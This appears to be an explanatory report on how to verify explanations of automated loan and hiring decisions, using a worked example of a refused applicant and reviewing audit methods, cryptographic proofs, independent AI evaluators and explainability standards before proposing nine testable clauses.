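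Producing the packets seems to take little computation. The prototype generated 4,120 a second with 32 parallel processes, far more than a bank needs. The paper also reports a time for a single process that works out at about 82,000 a second, so the two figures probably don't cover the same steps.

A signed packet proves what the bank recorded, which may not be what happened. If the bank recorded that it refused Ana for moving home too often, the signature would still be valid, although she could use the packet as evidence against the bank. The bank could also leave her decision out of the log. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the company creating the packets is honest, but that is what an outsider wants to check. If the bank had to print the packet's hash on Ana's letter, she could show that her case was missing from the log.

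The packets also support a test for discrimination that relies on a diagram drawn by the company. The diagram shows how features influence one another and marks which routes from, for example, gender to the decision are acceptable. The test changes people's gender, lets the effect spread only along the unacceptable routes, and counts how many decisions change. With simulated loan applicants and a model that discriminated directly, 43% of decisions changed. When the researchers left the direct route out of the diagram, the figure fell to 1.2%, the same as when there was no discrimination. A company could therefore hide discrimination by leaving a route out of its diagram, and the result would still be correctly signed.

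### Re-running sampled decisions

Once a company has a committed specification and a log, an auditor can draw cases from the log at random and repeat them. For Ana's case she would make four checks:

1. The recorded data give the recorded score of 36.
2. The score gives the recorded decision under the cut-off in force that day, which was 48.
3. The change in the letter would have reversed the decision: with 5 years in her job, Ana scores 48.
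4. No other candidate ranks higher: on the bank's scale, 3 more years in the job is the smallest sufficient change.

If the bank had written to Ana about income, the letter would have passed the first three checks and failed the fourth. An auditor who tests only whether explanations are true will therefore miss cherry-picking.

An auditor can re-run a case to check that the company's letter matches its stated procedure, but this won't reveal runs the company discarded or errors in the data. The auditor starts from the same record as the company, so if the €8,000 debt belongs to someone else, Ana still scores 36. The auditor also needs a saved copy of the model that made the decision. If it was a language model whose answers vary, the auditor can only compare how often each outcome occurs.

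### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A company that won't let an auditor see its model could use a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. ExpProof applies it to LIME explanations. At Ana's bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and a random number of its own. The layout of the model and the settings for LIME can be public.
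2. Ana sends her data and another random number. The bank must add the two numbers and use the sum to generate the 300 imaginary applicants that LIME needs. Neither side can steer the result, so the bank can't keep trying seeds until it likes the explanation.
3. The bank runs the model on the imaginary applicants, fits LIME's simple model to the results, and sends Ana the decision, the explanation and a proof.
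4. Ana's computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

Calculations take far longer inside such a proof than outside it, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating all of LIME there. Fitting the simple model means searching for the best weights, but the bank only has to prove that the weights it found are very close to the best, which takes much less work.

On a server with 64 processors, making a proof for standard LIME typically took 1.17 minutes and at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. At the typical speed, a bank that refused 1,000 people a day would keep one such server busy for 19 and a half hours a day. Proofs for BorderLIME, a variant that explains the nearest point where the decision changes, took 4.85 minutes. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests, which combine the votes of many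 decision trees, had only five or six trees. The neural networks also lost about 1% of their accuracy because the researchers had to round the networks' weights. These results don't show that the method is practical for larger models.

The proof guarantees that the decision and the explanation came from the same committed model and that the bank ran LIME correctly. It doesn't guarantee that LIME answers Ana's question well. A company could still train a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, and Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a further proof of how the company trained the model. The proof also doesn't cover any part of the decision made outside the model, such as a reviewer's judgement.

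The idea isn't limited to LIME. Proving that a counterfactual works should take much less computation, since it needs two runs of the model instead of 300. It would be harder to prove that no smaller change would have worked, because for many kinds of model even finding the smallest change is impractical.

### Testing each decision for bias

An auditor can also ignore the company's explanation and test the decision directly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running the model twice for each applicant, once with the real data and once with protected characteristics such as sex, race and age set to those of the advantaged group. The difference is the shift:

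shift = score with real data − score with the advantaged group's characteristics

If an auditor changes only a protected characteristic in an application and the decision changes as well, the auditor knows that the decision depended on that characteristic. A letter to the applicant that cited only her lack of experience would have left this out.

Barach tested the method on 14,653 census records, using a model he had trained to stand in for hiring software. Changing the protected characteristics altered 8.0% of decisions. Rejections became acceptances in 0.9% of all decisions, and acceptances became rejections in the other 7.1%, which is odd if the new characteristics were advantageous. The audit may have been wrong to treat people under 40 as the advantaged group, since older people often earn more. The exact percentages therefore need some caution.

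A company can use the results to decide which cases its staff should review. When Barach sorted decisions by the size of the shift, reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the people whom the protected characteristics had harmed. Reviewing 5% of decisions by group membership found 6% of them. But an auditor could do better by reading just the rejections that became acceptances, which made up 0.9% of the decisions and, by the study's definition, included everyone harmed.

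The audit's own explanations can be incomplete. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3, about 38 points more, with the advantaged group's characteristics. The explanation accounted for only 21.5 of those points, attributing 9.8 to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. This breakdown comes from a simpler model that imitates the real one, which produced the 38-point difference.

The audit also tests only the characteristics on its list. Women's acceptance rate was 8% of men's at first and rose to 45% when Barach reversed every decision the test had flagged. That is still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. Education and working hours, which the audit treated as legitimate, accounted for much of the remaining difference. Ana's bank has no input for sex, so the audit would show a shift of zero for every applicant, even if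 counting years in the job disadvantages mothers.

### Who does the checking

Most of these checks require access to the model and the records, and the company usually decides who gets it. In late 2026, AI developers gave some outsiders much more access, but for assessing the safety of their models, not for checking explanations of decisions about individuals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish.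 It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic on a study of how fast the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, without payment from Anthropic, and holding about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that the public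 can't see. Ana would be in a similar position if an auditor told her that her explanation was correct but couldn't show her why. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this for the part it covers, because she can check the proof herself.

OpenAI has made narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI under defined access rules and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests of model behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access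 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Access doesn't make an auditor independent. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms protect METR's freedom to publish, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

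Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those inspectors don't need the bank's permission to be there. Ana's bank may well have a supervisor with the legal power to see its files, whereas an employer that buys hiring software often has no such supervisor. An evaluator working at the software's provider wouldn't solve the problem either, because the deployer has the cut-off, the applicants' data and the letters.

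Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's specific claims and report the results publicly. The principles are about AI systems that might secretly work against their developers, but they suit explanations well. Ana's bank could claim that every refusal letter it sent in 2026 gave the explanation that its committed specification ranked first. If an auditor drew 299 of those letters at random, re-ran them and found no exceptions, she could report with 95% confidence that the claim was false for fewer than 1% of the letters. If the bank had sent 100,000 letters, nearly 1,000 people could still have received a cherry-picked explanation.

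## What a rigorous standard would have to contain

An auditor needs a rule for what makes a letter wrong before she can count the wrong letters in a sample. Several organisations have published documents that might provide one. A simple way to compare them is to ask whether Ana's bank would violate any of them by sending the false letter that blamed the refusal on her moving home too often.

### What the existing documents require

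*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explainable system should give reasons for its outputs that its intended readers can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced them. It should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. The letter about moving home gives a reason that Ana understands but that is incorrect, so it breaks the principle of accuracy. The principles set no pass mark, and in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to measure an explanation's accuracy.

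TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes the available methods, lists the groups of people who may want explanations, and gives guidance on choosing a method for each group. It sets no level that an explanation must reach, so no explanation from the bank could fail to meet it.

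The engineering association IEEE tried to write a transparency standard that a company could fail. IEEE (2021) describes the standard, numbered 7001, as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It covers software that can cause economic harm as well as robots. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, describes the draft, which sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the feature that defines each level is present. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?"

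The draft's minimum was very low. A system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a user manual was enough. The draft defined transparency as honest information, so the letter about moving home would not qualify. But an assessor could confirm that a "why" function exists without checking whether its answers are true. It is also unclear which group Ana belongs to, since the users of the bank's software are its staff.

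British guidance is more specific about what to tell people. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes the six types of explanation that the regulator developed with the Alan Turing Institute:

- the rationale for the decision
- who is responsible for the system and for reviewing its decisions
- which data the company used, and where they came from
- what the company did to make its decisions fair
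- how it made the system accurate, secure and reliable
- how it considered the system's impact on people

Each type of explanation can include information about the company's procedures and about the individual decision. A bank could therefore write at length about its careful procedures and very little about Ana. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, describes the guidance as good practice and not a statutory code. Companies choose which types to prioritise, and they complete the checklists themselves. The false letter might break data protection law, but the bank couldn't fail the guidance itself.

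Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, can put more pressure on companies. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, banks and insurers should set explainability requirements for their models and have someone independent of the developers check that the outputs meet them. They should also keep retired models, with their documentation, for a set period. But each bank chooses its own explainability requirements and retention period. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to a company's reputation, so under this guideline a false letter to Ana is mainly a problem if it harms the bank.

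### One European standard finished

The AI Act gives companies a strong reason to follow the European Union's harmonised standards. If a high-risk AI system conforms to one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

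In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure, which they call exceptional and temporary. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft goes well, and deal with any comments in the next version. A mistake that someone points out in a draft may therefore remain in the published standard.

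The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the internal quality management procedures of companies that provide AI systems. Good procedures make false explanations less likely, but they don't show that a particular explanation is true.

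The other harmonised standards were still in development in October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment, but none of the titles mentions explaining a decision to the person affected. The transparency draft seems closest, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If Ana's bank bought its software, the draft may be aimed mainly at the supplier, although the bank has to explain the refusal.

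### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

Until there is a standard, companies need another way to choose an explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method cites features that had no influence and whether small changes to the input alter the explanation. Most of the methods appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. ChatGPT suggested the initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

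A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, they decided that an explanation should cite all the features that mattered and no others, be stable, and be short. It should also resist manipulation to some extent. They sorted these properties into three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and calculated a score for each:

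group score = sum of (weight × rating / 5) ÷ sum of weights

A required property has a weight of 1, and a partly required one has a weight of 0.5. The overall score is the average of the three groups. Sovrano and colleagues list the three best overall scores, and the rest of this table follows from their ratings:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
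| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules fitted with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (smallest sets of present and absent features that matter) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE scores low on robustness because its counterfactuals change from run to run. Its ratings of 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation give a robustness score of (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.40. If fixing the random seeds raised its stability rating to 4, its robustness score would be 0.80 and it would tie with SHAP overall. Fixed seeds might not raise the rating that far, because two similar applicants could still get different explanations. Still, how a company sets up a method can matter as much as which method it picks.

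The ranking is fragile in other ways. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the order of the methods, but Sovrano and colleagues didn't report the same test for their ratings. The methods in second to fifth place are only about 0.01 apart. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the proof that its values can't reliably show what a change would do. The researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance.

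### Nine clauses and their tests

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes what software developers need to know before they can build an explanation feature: who needs the explanation, in what context and form, in how much detail, and how to check the result. A requirement has to be specific enough that people can tell whether the software meets it, but too much detail may make it impossible to build.

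The nine clauses below are a synthesis intended to meet this need when a decision is about an individual. No standards body has adopted them, and a regulator would have to adjust the numbers for each field.

| Clause | What the company must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Foil | State the outcome, the alternative it is explaining against, and any other outcomes open to the person | Every sampled letter includes these, and the cited change leads to the stated alternative |
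| Specification | Register one explanation specification for each system before using it | An auditor who follows the specification gets the letter that the company sent |
| Faithfulness | Make only true claims about the model | Claims about one person hold in every re-run; general rules hold for at least 95% of the refused and 95% of the approved applicants they cover |
| Differences | Report how far another distance scale or equally accurate models would change the result | An auditor recalculates the figures, using at least 100 models |
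| Advice | State the conditions and expiry date of any advice | At least 95% of people who met the conditions in time got the promised outcome |
| Data | Show the person the data used and their sources, and correct mistakes | Sampled data match their sources; the company decides again within 30 days of a correction |
| Repeated runs | Follow the majority of runs if outputs vary | The majority is at least two standard errors from 50%; otherwise a person decides |
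| Records | Keep everything needed to repeat the decision | The company reproduces every sampled decision and letter, or the rates if outputs vary |
| Audit | Let an outsider draw letters at random | The auditor finds no exceptions in 299 letters, or at most one in 473 |

The default foil is the outcome the person applied for, but she can name another. The specification has to include a search that may change any feature. Otherwise a company could register a procedure that never mentions age or gender. Someone independent of the developers should also approve the distance scale and the ranking, as OSFI expects for the models themselves.

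The faithfulness test allows no errors in claims about individuals, because a company can check each claim by running a predictable model once before sending the letter. The company may call a change the smallest only if it can prove that it is. The test for general rules counts refused and approved applicants separately, so that a rule such as "the bank approves everyone" can't pass.

Tests of general rules should use real applicants' data. Phillips and colleagues describe a trick in which a company wraps a biased model in software that recognises the slightly altered profiles LIME generates. The software uses the biased model for real people and something harmless for the altered profiles, so LIME describes behaviour that no applicant encounters. A company could try the same trick on an auditor who tests counterfactuals. The advice clause provides a second check because it is based on what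 happened to real people who made the advised changes.

Under the clause on differences, the company reports how many of the 100 models would approve the person. If at least 20 would, she can have a member of staff review the refusal without producing new evidence. The company also tells the regulator what share of its letters would give a different first explanation if it used a second standard scale.

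The language model shortlisted Ana's CV in 110 of 200 repeated runs, or 55%. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.035, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 62%. Because that range includes rates below 50%, a recruiter should decide. The employer would need about 400 runs to establish that a rate of 55% is a majority. If the model had shortlisted her in 130 of the 200 runs, the plausible range would be 58% to 72%, and the employer could follow the majority.

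The audit clause offers two sample sizes so that a careful company doesn't have to fail because of one honest mistake. If 0.1% of a bank's letters are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and the bank would fail. Allowing one wrong letter in a sample of 473 gives the same 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, and reduces the bank's risk of failing to about 8%. The bank has to choose the sample size before the audit, because otherwise it could fail with one and try again with the other.

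### What today's methods could pass

| Clause | Scorecard | Complex model for tabular data | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the possible outcomes are fixed |
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Only if the model version stays fixed |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes for tested changes; rarely for "smallest" | Only for rates over many runs |
| Differences | Yes | Partly | No |
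| Advice | Yes, with a guarantee | Yes, with a guarantee | Rarely |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company saves everything the model read |
| Repeated runs | One run is enough | One run is usually enough | Yes, but it can be expensive |
| Records | Yes | Yes | Only if the company can keep the model |
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A scorecard can pass every clause, as long as the bank guarantees its advice for a stated period. Retraining it 100 times costs little.

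A company with a complex tabular model can usually meet the faithfulness clause by leaving the word "smallest" out of its letters. It would have to report its disagreement figure as a minimum, because retraining finds only some of the equally accurate models.

The clause on differences is hardest to meet with language models, because an employer can't train 100 equally accurate ones. It could compare a few suppliers' models or reword its instructions, but neither would show how many equally accurate models would have shortlisted Ana. An auditor also can't check single decisions, only rates.

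An employer can pass the clauses on specification and records if it downloads an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and keeps a copy. If it rents a model instead, it can't stop the supplier from changing it. Delaunay's typed decision models would need only one run per CV.

### Ana's explanation record

If Ana's bank followed the nine clauses, its record of her refusal could look like this. The dates, sources and version number are invented.

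| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Loan refused on 1 December 2026; the rule decided without a reviewer |
| Foil | Loan approved; the bank offers no other kind of loan |
| Specification | Version 7, registered on 2 March 2026; cut-off 48 |
| Data | Income €40,000 (payslips); debt €8,000 (credit agency); 2 years in job (employer's letter) |
| Calculation | 40 − 12 + 8 = 36, which is 12 points short |
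| First-ranked explanation | With 5 years in her job instead of 2, and the same income and debt, she would have got the loan |
| Other sufficient changes | €12,000 more income, or no debt |
| Check against the model | Each of the three changes gives a score of 48 |
| Different scale | Using the full range of each feature, €12,000 more income would rank first |
| Equally accurate models | 30 of 100 approve and 70 refuse, so she can have a member of staff review the refusal |
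| Advice | Stay in the present job, pay off €5,400, take on no new debt, keep the same income and reapply between 1 December 2027 and 1 March 2028 |
| Guarantee | The bank will lend to her if she meets these conditions, even if its rule has changed |
| Corrections | The bank will decide again within 30 days if she shows that a figure is wrong |
| Repeated runs | One; the rule gives the same result every time |
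| Records | The bank keeps the data, the rule and this record until 1 December 2032 |
| Audit | Entry 48,213 in the log from which the auditor draws letters |

The advice differs from the explanation because Ana can't add 3 years to her time in the job by next December. After one more year she would have 12 points for her time in the job, and with her debt down to €2,600 she would score 40 − 3.9 + 12 = 48.1. To pay off €5,400 in a year, she would need €450 a month. That may be hard for her, but the bank doesn't have to guess what a new employer would pay.

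She doesn't need to see the whole record at once. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute recommend giving people the most relevant information first and making the rest easy to get. The letter could begin: "You scored 36 points and needed 48. With the same income and debt, 5 years in your job instead of 2 would have been enough. So would €12,000 more income, or no debt." It could then give her three figures, the advice, how to ask for a review and where to find the full record.

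### Objections

Small companies may struggle to pay for all this. After Canadian firms asked for clarity about proportionality, OSFI tied its expectations to an institution's size, risk and complexity, among other things. But a false letter from a small lender harms Ana as much as one from a large lender, so it seems fairer to let the cost depend on the model rather than the lender's size. A lender with a scorecard, for example, could do most of the calculations in a spreadsheet.

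The audit is harder to shrink. If a lender refuses 200 people a year, an auditor would have to check 155 of the letters to be 95% sure of catching an error rate of 1%. Ten such lenders using the same software could share an audit of about 280 letters, or 28 each. That would be good evidence about the software, but weaker evidence that each lender's staff sent the letters the software produced.

Language models are slow to test. At the 18.5 seconds per answer that Delaunay measured for a small reasoning model, 200 runs for each of 80 applicants would take one graphics card more than three days. An employer could shorten this by stopping early when the result is clear, provided the specification states the rule for stopping. If it still can't complete the runs, it can let a recruiter decide.

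Applicants could use explanations to game the system and get decisions they shouldn't. This worry is weakest where the change is real and the company can verify it. If Ana pays off €5,400, she has less debt to service, and the bank can check with the credit agency. The worry is stronger for a CV, where an applicant might learn that a certain phrase gets people shortlisted. But a model that rewards a phrase whether or not it is true already favours people who happen to use it, and the employer should want to know that.

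Fraud detection is a better case for secrecy, because telling a suspected fraudster what gave him away could help him avoid detection next time. A company could give the full record to a regulator or court, and give the person the data and a way to challenge it. The exception should cover only details that would help someone evade detection, or companies would have an incentive to label more decisions as fraud prevention.

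Useful explanations can expose the model. A competitor could work out the bank's weights from Ana's letter, and a bank that uses a simple scorecard probably can't give useful explanations and keep the rule secret. A complex model is safer, though many applicants could pool their letters to work it out. The clauses don't require a company to publish anything more, because it can register the specification as a hash.

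A certificate might persuade people that a decision was fair when it shows only that the explanation was accurate. An annex to the draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among such risks. Ana's bank could meet all nine clauses with a rule that disadvantages people who have taken years off work to raise children.

Winfield and colleagues faced a similar problem with their standard. They consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want companies to report the level reached for each group. A certificate for explanations could likewise list the result for each clause, the number of letters checked, the date and the model version. It could also expire when the company changes the model. It should state that the auditor didn't assess whether the decisions were justified. Few applicants will read that, so the objection still partly holds.

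A regulator could avoid much of this testing by allowing only readable models for serious decisions. The argument for such a ban is that a company chooses its model, so if it owes people a true explanation and can't get one from the model it prefers, it should use another. Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release* notes that Canada's new guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

A ban would also harm some applicants. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who would repay, a scorecard wrongly refuses 50 and a neural network wrongly refuses 40. The ban would then deny loans to ten more people so that everyone refused could have an explanation that an auditor can fully check. That may be worth it, especially as some of the 50 could use their explanations to get the decision reversed, but the regulator would need to know the real numbers.

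Handing the decision to a person doesn't easily solve the problem either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. An employer could instead adapt Leonelli's proposal by using a language model only to extract facts from CVs, showing each applicant those facts, and using a scorecard to make the shortlist. Ana could then correct a misread date, although the scorecard would omit any strength its designers hadn't thought to include.

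Restricting models according to the clauses they fail therefore seems better than banning whole types of model. A company that can't reproduce its model's decisions, or can't show that its letters are true, should have a person decide any case the model would refuse. A company that fails only the clause on differences could keep using the model and offer everyone it refuses a review by staff.
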